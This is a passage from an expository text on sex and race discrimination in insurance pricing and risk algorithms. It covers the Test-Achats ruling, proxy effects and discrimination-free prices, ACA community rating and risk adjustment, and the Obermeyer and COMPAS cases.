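Neither ruling applies to a policy bought directly from an insurer, because Title VII governs employment. The *Manhart* majority said that an employer could set aside equal sums for all its workers and let each retiree buy the largest annuity available on the open market. Burger thought this anomalous, because the insurer could then use the same tables that the employer could not.

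An economic argument supports drawing the line there, whether or not Congress had it in mind. The department had charged equal contributions since 1975 and could point to no adverse selection. Stevens presumed that few men would quit a job to get a slightly cheaper pension elsewhere. A company that sells individual annuities can lose customers more easily, because they can switch to a cheaper seller without changing jobs.

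In the 1970s and 1980s, feminists tried to extend equal treatment to the open market, and the National Organization for Women challenged how banks and insurers classified risk. According to Actuarial Review, this campaign is the central focus of a paper by the sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman. The United States has long banned classifying by sex in credit, as it has in employment and housing, but Krippner (2024), in *Gendered Market Devices*, calls insurance the country's last bastion of open and lawful discrimination. Equal prices also complicate such campaigns because they do not help all women. They raise women's pensions, but they also raise the price of life insurance for women and of car insurance for young women, who cost less to cover than men.

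### The Test-Achats ruling

The European Union went much further in 2011, in a case brought by two men and the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats. *Injustice by Generalization* identifies the men as van Vugt and Basselier, Belgians who complained that they paid more for life insurance than women of the same age.

EU legislation from 2004 prohibited sex-based differences in individual premiums and benefits. But it let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, and every member state used this exemption for life insurance. In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption, effective 21 December 2012, because an exemption with no time limit defeated the legislation's aim of equal treatment. The Court did not find the insurers' statistics wrong, and it relied less than Stevens had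 on the idea that averages do not accurately describe individuals.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the ban covers only new contracts. Insurers may still collect data on sex, use it to calculate their reserves, and aim their advertising at men or women. They may also charge more for factors that correlate with sex, as long as these are "true risk factors in their own right". For example, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not for a driver's height or weight.

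The Commission also had to explain why insurers could still lawfully use age. It answered that the legislature had treated men and women as comparable for insurance, but not people of different ages. An actuary would find this odd, because both sex and age predict death. The distinction makes sense only as a decision about which differences should count. The argument in *Manhart* also ended with that kind of decision.

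The European rule for workplace pensions and private annuities is almost the reverse of the American one. A separate EU directive on employment let occupational pension schemes pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified it, and the Commission said the ruling did not affect this. A European insurer selling a private annuity therefore had to ignore sex, while a workplace pension scheme could take it into account.

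### What happened to prices and customers

Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011), which draws on a study for the German insurers' association, forecast that life insurance premiums for 40-year-old women would rise by around 30 percent or more, car premiums for 20-year-old women would rise by at least 11 percent, and annuity income for 65-year-old men would fall by around 5 percent or more. It also predicted that a single price for men and women would be higher than the average of their old prices, because insurers would not know in advance how many of each they would attract.

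Oxera looked for evidence in the Netherlands and Belgium, where car insurers had used unisex prices since 2008. In the Netherlands, 20-year-olds of both sexes paid about 80 percent more than 40-year-olds. In countries where insurers still priced by sex, the surcharge for young drivers was 60 to 70 percent for men and 35 to 40 percent for women. Dutch insurers seemed to be charging young women close to a young man's rate. But Oxera took these premiums from quotes on price-comparison websites. It also had no Dutch figures from before 2008, so young Dutch drivers may already have been paying a high surcharge before unisex pricing.

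British figures have similar weaknesses and point the other way. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) cites the comparison site GoCompare, which looked at 7 million quotes from the year after November 2012. Average quotes fell by £59 for women overall but rose by £9 for women aged 17 to 20. Not every quote leads to a sale, the people asking for quotes can change from month to month, and premiums may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the ruling. Neither set of figures can show how much the ban changed the gap between men's and women's premiums.

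Michael Gove, then Britain's justice secretary, had said that the Court increased the price of insurance for women. Gil-Bazo replied that the Court set no prices and that insurers could have cut men's premiums instead. She is right about the law, but an insurer that has to cover its claims cannot normally charge everybody the lower of two prices, so the group that used to pay less will usually pay at least part of the difference.

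There is better evidence that customers moved. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* uses a long-running German household survey to compare how often men and women switched between public and private health insurance. The unisex rule made private cover relatively cheaper for women, and their likelihood of switching into it rose relative to men's. Switching from private to public insurance showed no such change. Because women have higher health costs on average, the study infers that the private insurers' risk pool got worse. This kind of adverse selection never appeared in the Los Angeles pension fund, but German customers, unlike the fund's members, could move without leaving their jobs.

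### How a model that never sees sex can price by it

Suppose men cost a car insurer 600 a year and women cost 400, whatever their job. The insurer has 1,000 builders, 90 percent of them men, and 1,000 nurses, 90 percent of them women. The insurer cannot legally use sex, so it deletes that column from its data and trains a model on occupation.

The model predicts the average cost for each occupation. Nine in ten builders are men, who cost 600 each, and one in ten are women, who cost 400 each, so the average for builders is 580. The average for nurses is 420. Both predictions are correct, but in this example being a builder has no effect on how anyone drives. Builders pay more only because a builder is probably a man.

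A female builder costs the insurer 400 but pays 580, while a male nurse costs 600 but pays 420. Men now pay 564 on average and women 436, so 128 of the original gap of 200 remains even though the insurer has followed the ban exactly. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because a model that minimises prediction error will use any input that helps. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that the risk is greatest in complex models with many inputs.

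Occupation would be easier to defend if it had an effect of its own. Suppose building work adds 40 a year to the cost of insuring someone, perhaps because builders drive home tired. Male builders then cost 640, female builders 440, and nurses the same as before. The model charges builders 620 and nurses 420. Only 40 of that 200 difference comes from the job, and the other 160 comes from sex.

This makes the Commission's test difficult to apply. Occupation is now a true risk factor in its own right, but its price is five times what it should be. Pinsent Masons' *Test Achats*, a law firm's guide to the ruling, warned insurers that higher premiums for builders could amount to indirect discrimination, because more men than women are builders. Banning the variable would remove the effect of tired driving along with the effect of sex, so the insurer needs a way to keep the 40 and remove the 160.

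### Averaging over sex

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a method for this in 2011. The insurer first trains a model that includes sex, so that occupation no longer stands in for it. It then calculates what each customer would pay as a man and as a woman, and averages the two using the same proportions for everybody.

In the simpler version of the example, the full model predicts a cost of 600 for men and 400 for women in both jobs. Half the customers are men, so builders and nurses all pay the average, 500. If building work adds 40 to the cost, the model predicts 640 for male builders and 440 for female builders. Every builder then pays 540, and nurses still pay 500.

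For a linear model the arithmetic can be written out. Let $X = 1$ for builders and 0 for nurses, and let $S = 1$ for men and 0 for women. The full model is

$$E[Y \mid X, S] = a + bX + cS,$$

where $b$ is the effect of the job and $c$ the effect of sex. If the insurer drops $S$ and fits the model again, the coefficient on $X$ becomes $b + c\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in the share of men between builders and nurses. Here $b = 40$, $c = 200$ and $\delta = 0.8$, which gives 200. The proxy effect $c\delta$ is large only when sex has a strong effect on costs and the permitted variable also reveals a good deal about sex.

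Lindholm and colleagues developed a general version, which they call the discrimination-free price. It works for any model and any number of inputs. An ordinary model that never sees sex produces

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{blind}}(x) = \sum_s E[Y \mid X=x, S=s]\; P(S=s \mid X=x),$$

while the discrimination-free price is

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{free}}(x) = \sum_s E[Y \mid X=x, S=s]\; P^*(S=s).$$

Only the last factor differs. The blind model weights the two costs by the probability that someone with these characteristics is a man or a woman, so it in effect uses the characteristics as a proxy for sex. The discrimination-free price uses fixed weights $P^*$, usually the proportions of men and women among all customers, so a person's occupation can no longer affect the premium by indicating their likely sex.

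The method gives up some accuracy. In the simpler example, nurses as a group cost 420 but pay 500, so a rival could offer them 450. Most of the women also pay more than under the blind model. The 900 who work as nurses each pay 80 more, while the 100 who work as builders each save 80. Removing a proxy has this effect when the protected group is cheaper to insure. Someone who supports the method as a way of helping women in car insurance has misunderstood it, because its purpose is to stop sex from affecting the price at all.

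It also requires each customer's sex, because without it the insurer cannot separate the 40 from the 160. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, note that collecting this information may seem counterproductive under a law against discrimination. The EU rules allow insurers to collect it, but an insurer may still have too few cases. If it has only three female builders, its estimate of what female builders cost will be poor whatever method it uses.

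### Proxy effects in a German insurer's prices

To test how much the choice of method matters, Aseervatham and colleagues used one German car insurer's contracts from 2011, the year before the ban took effect. They kept liability policies with a single named driver, which left about 24,600 men and 13,100 women. Men paid €470 a year on average and women €457. Men's cars averaged 84 kilowatts of engine power and women's 68.

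They first used regression to reproduce the insurer's premiums from all its rating factors, including sex. Then they compared two ways of removing sex. One was to drop it and let the weights on the other factors adjust, which they expected to be the industry's usual approach. The other was Pope and Sydnor's method.

For most customers the two sets of prices were nearly the same, so deleting sex removed almost all of its effect. The prices differed more for young and old drivers, especially young women. The formula above suggests why the young were affected, since sex matters most to their accident risk and engine power predicts sex better among them than among older drivers. At ages 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59, compared with 82 and 71 at ages 51 to 55.

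This is much better evidence than website quotes, because it covers actual contracts and separates the proxy effect from the ordinary effect of driving a powerful car. But Aseervatham and colleagues simulated what insurers might do rather than examining premiums after the ban, and they studied one company with a fairly short list of rating factors. They also found that changing the pricing formula could easily strengthen the proxy effect. The reassuring result for middle-aged drivers may not hold for a model with hundreds of inputs, which could probably predict a driver's sex far better than engine power does.

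### Fairness tests that a discrimination-free price fails

The discrimination-free prices of 540 for builders and 500 for nurses do not reflect sex, but they fail the usual statistical fairness criteria. Men pay 536 on average and women 504, which violates demographic parity. Builders of both sexes pay 540, but women cost the insurer 440 on average and men 640, which violates calibration within groups. If the insurer flagged everyone who pays 540 as high-risk, it would flag about 90 percent of men who make no claim and about 10 percent of women who make no claim, which violates error-rate balance. These prices fail all three criteria at once, whereas the impossibility theorems, discussed later with the COMPAS dispute, concern conflicts between the criteria.

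Lindholm and colleagues construct a more surprising case, in which sex does not help predict claims once the insurer knows the permitted factors. One permitted factor determines a customer's average claims, and a second affects only how widely claims vary around that average. The first is weakly correlated with sex and the second strongly. The obvious price is the average claim given the first factor, and it has no proxy effect to remove. It still fails three fairness criteria: demographic parity, a version of error-rate balance for sums of money, and a strict form of calibration.

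The price fails only the strict form of calibration, which requires men and women who pay the same premium to have the same distribution of claims. In this example, their average claims are equal and only the spread differs, so the price meets calibration within groups as this reference defines it. Lindholm and colleagues suggest looking for weaker forms of the criteria.

Their objection to demographic parity is more practical. Whether a rating factor correlates with sex depends on who a company's customers are, so one insurer might have to drop a factor that its competitor could keep, even if the factor predicted claims equally well for both.

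Conditional demographic parity has the opposite weakness. If occupation is on the list of legitimate factors, the test compares builders only with builders and nurses only with nurses. Prices of 620 and 420 pass as easily as 540 and 500, because everyone in the same job pays the same. The test cannot detect a proxy effect in a variable already declared legitimate. To find such an effect, regulators need to compare the blind model with one that includes the protected characteristic, and later work on race in car insurance uses tests of this kind.

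### Using data on sex without seeing it

Some insurers may be unable or unwilling to hold data on a protected characteristic. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, propose leaving the data with a trusted third party, which need not know anyone's true sex either. A random process reverses some customers' answers before they are stored. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being stored correctly, for example, no single record shows a customer's sex with certainty.

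The averages remain recoverable. In the insurance example, nine in ten of the people recorded as men really are men, and their average cost is 580. People recorded as women cost 420 on average. If $m$ and $w$ are the true costs, then

$$0.9m + 0.1w = 580 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1m + 0.9w = 420,$$

which gives $m = 600$ and $w = 400$. The third party can do the same thing inside a pricing model and return premiums that average over sex.

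More privacy makes the estimates less reliable. At a setting of 70 percent, the recorded groups cost 540 and 460, so the correction has to multiply the gap of 80 by 2.5, which also multiplies any random error in it. At 50 percent, the records contain no information. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 5,000 customers, accuracy fell mildly between settings of 90 and 80 percent and more sharply at 70. Their method also worked on real health-cost data for 1,338 Americans, with larger errors at the noisier settings.

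If the records' error rate is unknown, the third party has to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues find customers whose other data make their sex certain, then check how often their recorded sex matches. The fix therefore works best where sex is easiest to infer from permitted data, which is also where proxy effects are hardest to avoid. Underestimating the share of correct records did more damage than overestimating it, because underestimating makes the correction too large.

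### Multicalibration

Denuit and colleagues instead want fair premiums to be calibrated within groups, which they call multicalibration, a term from computer science. This is appealing in insurance because people who pay the same premium get the same return on average, whichever group they belong to.

They also prove that an insurer generally cannot satisfy this condition for a characteristic it is not allowed to use. In the driver example, if everyone pays 500, women get back 400 on average and men 600. Correcting both figures requires charging women less than men, which the EU forbids. So a regulator who bans pricing by sex cannot also demand calibration for each sex, unless men and women who pay the same premium already have the same average claims, in which case the ban would hardly matter.

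Denuit and colleagues therefore intend the method for features that insurers may lawfully use but that attract complaints, such as disability, or a permitted factor closely correlated with sex. Their procedure sorts customers into ten bands by premium. Within each band, it compares each group's premiums with its claims, moves the premiums a fifth of the way towards the claims, and repeats until the corrections are negligible. Where a group has few customers in a band, the procedure relies more on the average error for the whole band, so that a handful of accidents does not move the price too much.

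They tested this on 677,991 French car insurance policies, using vehicle age as the sensitive feature. The corrected premiums predicted claims better than the original ones on data not used to train the model. About 96 percent of the improvement in their main measure of error came from matching premiums to claims in each band overall, and the rest came from matching them for each group of vehicles. Accuracy should improve here, because this fairness rule requires more accurate prices within each group. The rule would not satisfy someone who thinks a woman should pay the same as a man even when she costs less to insure.

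## Health insurance, shared risk and the prediction of cost

In much of the American market, health insurers must charge men and women the same. They must also ignore whether a customer is ill, which predicts claims far better than sex does. Both rules come from the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which has governed prices for individual and small-employer policies since 2014.

The pricing section of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lets the premium for a given plan vary only with the customer's age, location and tobacco use, and whether the plan covers one person or a family. Insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most one and a half times as much as other people. They must accept everyone who applies, but may limit applications to certain times of year. Shortly before these rules took effect, CMS, the federal agency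 that oversees the market, counted 45 states where people with past or current medical problems were not guaranteed individual cover, and 43 where insurers could charge them more for it.

Pricing based only on a short list of permitted factors is often called community rating. It amounts to conditional demographic parity with four legitimate factors. Two 40-year-old non-smokers in the same town pay the same for the same plan, even if one has kidney failure and costs fifty times as much to insure. The limit on age works like the α of Zhang and colleagues, because it sets the smallest permissible ratio between two premiums, in this case one third.

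### How a single price can empty a pool

Suppose four people have expected medical costs of 100, 200, 300 and 400 a year. Each will pay up to 40 more than their expected cost to avoid the risk, so their limits are 140, 240, 340 and 440. If an insurer charged each person their expected cost, all four would buy insurance.

An insurer that must charge everyone the same price starts at the average cost, 250. That is more than the first two people will pay, so they leave. The other two cost 350 on average, so the insurer raises the price to 350, which is 10 more than the third person will pay. That person leaves too, the price rises to 400, and only the costliest person still has insurance.

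The equal price was meant to help that fourth person, who ends up paying 400, the same as under prices based on health. The other three have lost cover that each of them valued at 40 more than it cost to provide. So in a voluntary market, community rating can make healthy people worse off without making the sickest any better off. If all four were willing to pay 150 above their own cost, however, they would all stay insured at 250.

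Before the rules took effect, *Obamacare and Insurance Rating Rules*, from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, predicted something like the first outcome. It argued that the limit on age rating and the ban on excluding existing illnesses would destabilise the market.

### Mandates and subsidies

A legal requirement to buy insurance can keep healthy people from leaving the pool. The first person values the insurance at 140, so at a price of 250, the penalty for going without must be at least 110 to keep them in. The Affordable Care Act originally included such a tax penalty, but Congress cut it to zero starting in 2019.

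A subsidy can do the same job. If the government pays each buyer a flat amount, the pool settles as follows.

| Subsidy per buyer | Who buys | Price | Buyer pays | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fourth person only | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 20 | Third and fourth | 350 | 330 | 40 |
| 60 | Second, third and fourth | 300 | 240 | 180 |
| 110 | All four | 250 | 140 | 440 |

Keeping everyone insured costs the government 440 of the 1,000 in claims. In principle 120 would be enough, since the first and healthiest person needs only 110 to stay, the second needs 10 and the others need nothing. But a subsidy that gives the most to the healthiest person would be hard to defend.

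The Act's main subsidy caps what a household pays for a standard plan at a share of its income, and a tax credit covers the rest. When the premium rises, the credit rises with it, so a subsidised customer has little reason to leave. Taxpayers then pay part of the cost that healthy customers would otherwise pay alone.

These credits affect both what customers pay and how many enrol. Congress made them more generous in 2021, but the increase expired at the end of 2025. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) that the amount customers themselves paid then rose by 58 percent on average. The number of people with paid-up cover in February fell from 21.8 million to 19.2 million, or 12 percent. It fell in every state except New Mexico, where it grew by 14 percent. New Mexico was the only state that fully replaced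 the lost credits with its own money. Ohio and Oklahoma each lost about a third of their enrolment.

Officials at the federal health department instead pointed to their efforts against fraud and improper sign-ups, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ACA marketplace enrollment down by 3M as of February*. Those efforts probably account for some of the fall. The comparison between states cannot rule them out, because states that paid their own subsidies also ran their own marketplaces, which may have had fewer improper sign-ups to begin with. But in a KFF survey of people who had been enrolled in 2025, 9 percent said they were now uninsured, and eight in ten of those who had changed or lost their cover cited cost. Fictitious enrolments could not have produced these answers, so the lost credits must explain a good part of the decline.

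Insurers also believe that the people who left were healthier than those who stayed. KFF's *In Preliminary Rate Filings, ACA Marketplace Insurers Largely Propose Double-Digit Premium Increase* (2026) reports that insurers estimate a sicker pool added about four percentage points to premiums in 2026 and expect it to add another four in 2027. These are forecasts that insurers used to justify higher prices, not measurements. Removing fictitious enrolments would also raise the average cost per customer, because those enrolments produce no claims.

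If the estimates are right, adverse selection is happening in this market, but much more slowly than among the four people in the example. Premiums rose by a median of 20 percent in 2026, and KFF's *ACA Marketplace Insurers Are Proposing a Median Premium Increase of About 15%* (2026) reports a median proposed increase of about 15 percent for 2027, so most of the increase has other causes, mainly the rising price of care. Most customers still receive some credit, which protects them from higher premiums. Those with incomes of at least four times the poverty level, or $62,600 for a single person, now receive none. These customers are the most likely to behave like the four people in the example. The Heritage Foundation was right that the pricing rules put pressure on the market, but the market has survived with subsidies for more than a decade.

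### Payments between insurers

Even if nobody leaves the pool, each insurer gains by attracting healthy customers and avoiding sick ones. Suppose all four people buy insurance at 250, the first two from one company and the last two from another. Both companies collect 500, but the first pays 300 in claims and the second pays 700. The duty to accept every applicant does not prevent this, because a company can leave the best cancer hospital out of its network so that cancer patients choose another insurer. Life insurers in Massachusetts reacted to the 1884 law in much the same way, when they stopped soliciting Black customers.

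The Affordable Care Act deals with this through risk adjustment. A formula predicts each customer's cost from age, sex and diagnoses. Companies whose customers have low predicted costs then pay companies whose customers have high ones. In the example, the first company pays the second 200 and both break even.

The effect on an insurer's incentives follows from a line of algebra. Let $\hat{Y}$ be a customer's predicted cost, $Y$ their actual cost, and $\mu$ the average predicted cost in the market. If every customer pays $\mu$, the insurer's margin on one customer after the transfer is

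$$\mu + (\hat{Y} - \mu) - Y = \hat{Y} - Y.$$

The company's gain or loss on a customer equals the error in the prediction, so a sick customer is as profitable as a healthy one if the formula is right on average about both. The real formula also adjusts for local medical costs and other factors, but it rests on the same idea.

Under risk adjustment, the prediction of cost should be calibrated within groups, while the price should not depend on health at all. Elsewhere these aims compete because one number has to satisfy both. Here the prediction determines how money moves between insurers, and customers pay a price that does not depend on it. The formula can even use sex, which the law keeps out of the premium. *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification*, an article by the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, describes attitudes to insurance as pulled between assessing risk and distributing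 it, whereas risk adjustment assesses risk in order to distribute it.

CMS's *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026) puts the transfers for 2025 at 9 percent of all premiums, and at 11 percent of premiums in the main market for individuals. In that market, the quarter of insurers with the lowest claims paid in about 13 percent of their premiums on average, and the quarter with the highest claims received about 16 percent. Money is therefore moving from insurers with low claims to insurers with high claims, as intended, but these averages do not show whether each insurer received the right amount.

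Risk adjustment does not give healthy people a reason to buy insurance. Without a mandate or a subsidy, the first two people in the example would still leave at a price of 250, and no insurer would have low-cost customers and so be able to pay into the fund.

### Groups for whom the formula pays too little

If the formula predicts a cost of 300 for members of a group who actually cost 360, an insurer loses 60 on each of them and again has a reason to avoid them. The error can therefore affect which hospitals and drugs a plan covers, even though customers never see the formula.

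CMS recently corrected one such error. Some American Indians and Alaska Natives qualify for versions of the standard plans that charge them little or nothing when they see a doctor. The formula underpredicted insurers' spending on these members, so CMS recalculated the factors that apply to them for 2025. Part of the extra spending may occur because people use more care when it is free, but the insurer has to pay for it whatever the reason.

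Adding a factor for the underpaid group is the simplest correction. Multicalibration, the method of Denuit and colleagues, would be another. It would not conflict with the law as it does in pricing, because here it would change only what insurers pay one another. But it needs enough members in each group to distinguish a real error from a few expensive cases, and someone still has to decide which groups to check.

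A more detailed formula also gives insurers more ways to influence it. A recorded diagnosis can bring in money, so insurers have a reason to look for diagnoses and record every one. The share of individual customers with at least one condition that counts in the formula rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 23.4 percent in 2025. CMS warns that such changes can come from coding practices as well as worse health.

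No correction of this kind solves the problem of people receiving less care than they need. The formula learns from past spending, so if a group has had poor access to doctors, an accurate prediction of its costs will be low. Insurers will break even on the group's members at the current level of care and lose money if they improve that care.

### Which risks people should bear

Community rating makes healthy people pay more than they would if prices were based on health, so it needs a moral defence. The philosopher Norman Daniels offered one in 1990, when American insurers were testing applicants for HIV and turning away those who tested positive. Insurers said it was unfair to make people at low risk pay for people at high risk. Daniels replied that this confuses actuarial fairness with moral fairness. Insurers were assuming that people are entitled to profit from any trait that makes them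 cheap to insure, including good health, and that assumption itself needs a defence. In his view, medical care protects people's fair share of opportunities in life, so a just society ensures that everyone can get it, whatever their risk.

This argument does not depend on how a person became infected. It applies at least as well to genetic tests, since people do not choose their genes and a healthy person with a bad result may need coverage more than anyone. An insurer could accept the argument and still answer that society as a whole, not other policyholders, has the duty to pay. The Affordable Care Act divides the cost between policyholders, through equal premiums, and society, through tax credits.

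Smoking is the difficult case because many people who would willingly share the cost of an inherited disease see no reason to share the cost of illness caused by smoking. They seem to apply the principle that people should bear the risks they control and share the rest. This principle is appealing because it explains why a surcharge for a faulty gene seems cruel and a surcharge for smoking does not.

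But deciding what someone controls already involves a moral judgement, as Fröhlich and Williamson argued about people who live in earthquake zones. Three people with HIV may have the same medical costs, though one was infected at birth, one by a blood transfusion and one through sex. Under the principle of control, it seems that only the third should be charged more. Yet that person may have caught it from a husband or wife, and nearly everyone takes some risk of this sort. Charging them more assumes that people ought to pay for taking this kind of risk, and most of us do not think so about pregnancy or football. Smoking is not a simple case either, since many smokers became addicted in their teens.

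The American rules do not follow the principle of control. Nobody controls their age, yet age can triple a premium, while tobacco use can raise it only by half. Overeating and dangerous sports cannot raise it at all. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that incentives and adverse selection are both reasons to charge people for a risk without blaming them for it. Adverse selection fits the age rule well, because young adults are cheap to insure and would often be the first to drop their insurance if they had to pay as much as older people. Incentives fit the tobacco rule, but only if the surcharge leads people to stop smoking rather than drop their insurance.

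### Current rules on genetic tests and AI pricing

Genetic tests raise a further problem because people can avoid a bad result by not taking the test. In April 2026 the Australian parliament banned life insurers from using genetic test results. The Australian Human Rights Commission, in *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance*, cites research showing that fear of discrimination had deterred people from testing. A test can lead to earlier treatment, so using the results to set more accurate premiums may worsen people's health.

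Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that an insurer commits an offence if it asks for protected genetic information or uses it when deciding on life cover. The offence is strict liability, so a prosecutor need not prove intent. Parliament set 8 October 2026 as the start date.

Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* reports that the American ban on genetic discrimination, passed in 2008, covers health insurance but not life insurance, and that Britain still relies largely on a voluntary code. There is an economic reason to treat the two products differently. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers cannot base premiums on health, and risk adjustment compensates them for many expensive customers. Life insurance usually has neither subsidies nor transfers between companies,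 and a customer who learns that they are likely to die young can buy a very large policy. Australia's ban is meant to encourage more testing, at some risk of this adverse selection. It is not yet known whether many Australians will buy policies this way.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. This category does not include car insurance. The Act does not require insurers to meet any particular fairness criterion.

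These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The scope of the high-risk category is also in dispute. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give several pages to life and health insurance. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, Hadjistyllis (2026) notes that the final guidelines will determine which pricing models the AI Act covers. PensionsEurope (2026), a trade body for pension funds, has asked the Commission to delete a reference to personal pensions because the Act mentions only life and health insurance.

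### A score that predicted cost and missed illness

Risk adjustment needs a prediction of cost because its purpose is to repay insurers for what they spend. In the 2010s American hospitals and insurers used similar predictions for a different purpose, choosing patients for extra care. These "care management" programmes give patients help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so a commercial algorithm scored patients and the programmes admitted those with the highest scores. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

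Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had its scores for insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white. They could also see the algorithm's inputs and target variable, which is rare with commercial software. They could link each score to the patient's later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results.

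The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score was close to calibrated within groups as a forecast of cost. Black patients' costs were only 3 to 4 percent higher than those of white patients with similar scores. Among patients with a median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

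However, Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 percent more than the 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, more severe kidney failure and more anaemia. These measurements matter because the number of diagnoses depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the number of diagnoses would understate the gap.

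The cause was a difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers could not determine how much of this came from poverty, distrust of doctors or the way doctors treated them. Whatever the reasons, Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so an algorithm that predicted bills accurately predicted lower bills for them, and its users took a lower bill to mean a lower need.

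The usual checks would have missed this. The developer had already excluded race from the inputs, and a calibration test against cost would have shown little error. Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would have worsened the problem by requiring the hospital to select fewer Black patients, who made up about 18 percent of those above the automatic threshold but only 12 percent of the sample.

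To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation swapped patients directly, using illness that the hospital could observe only afterwards, so this increase did not come from fixing the algorithm, although it is often presented that way.

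In a separate experiment on the effect of the target variable, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The results below are for the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

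| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the model's top group. Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict, so the change made predictions of cost somewhat less accurate. That loss matters only if the aim is to find expensive patients. Even a hospital seeking only to save money had reason to avoid total cost as a target, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. The model trained to predict avoidable cost served that purpose better, and its top group included about 50% more Black patients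 than that of the total-cost model.

Doctors mostly followed the score and corrected little of the problem, although human review is a common safeguard for systems like this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference between the two figures is well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent.

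The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using the manufacturer's original inputs and training method, the two teams then trained the algorithm to predict an index that combined cost and health instead of future cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

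The replication makes the basic finding much stronger than a result from one hospital would be. But the 84 percent comes from a first trial on stored data, not from a programme that used the new score to enrol patients. Illness is also an imperfect target, because the sickest patients are not always the ones extra nursing would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume they are. A study that tested this assumption directly would need to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme.

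Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products reached patients. An audit like his requires a second measure of the outcome that isn't flawed in the same way as the first. The hospital could compare its bills with blood tests, but a court that uses rearrest to measure crime seldom has a comparable second measure.

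## The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorems

In 2013 and 2014, most people entering jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire for a program called COMPAS. The program, made by the company Northpointe, scored each person's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the scores. Its technical part, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to get a high score and then not reoffend. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both sides used the same records, and by early 2017 several researchers had proved that both could be right.

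### Two readings of the same records

ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people and matched them with court and jail records. Their best-known comparison used 7,214 people who were scored before trial and could be followed for two years. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 to 10 high. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, with some percentages calculated from the published counts.

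| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
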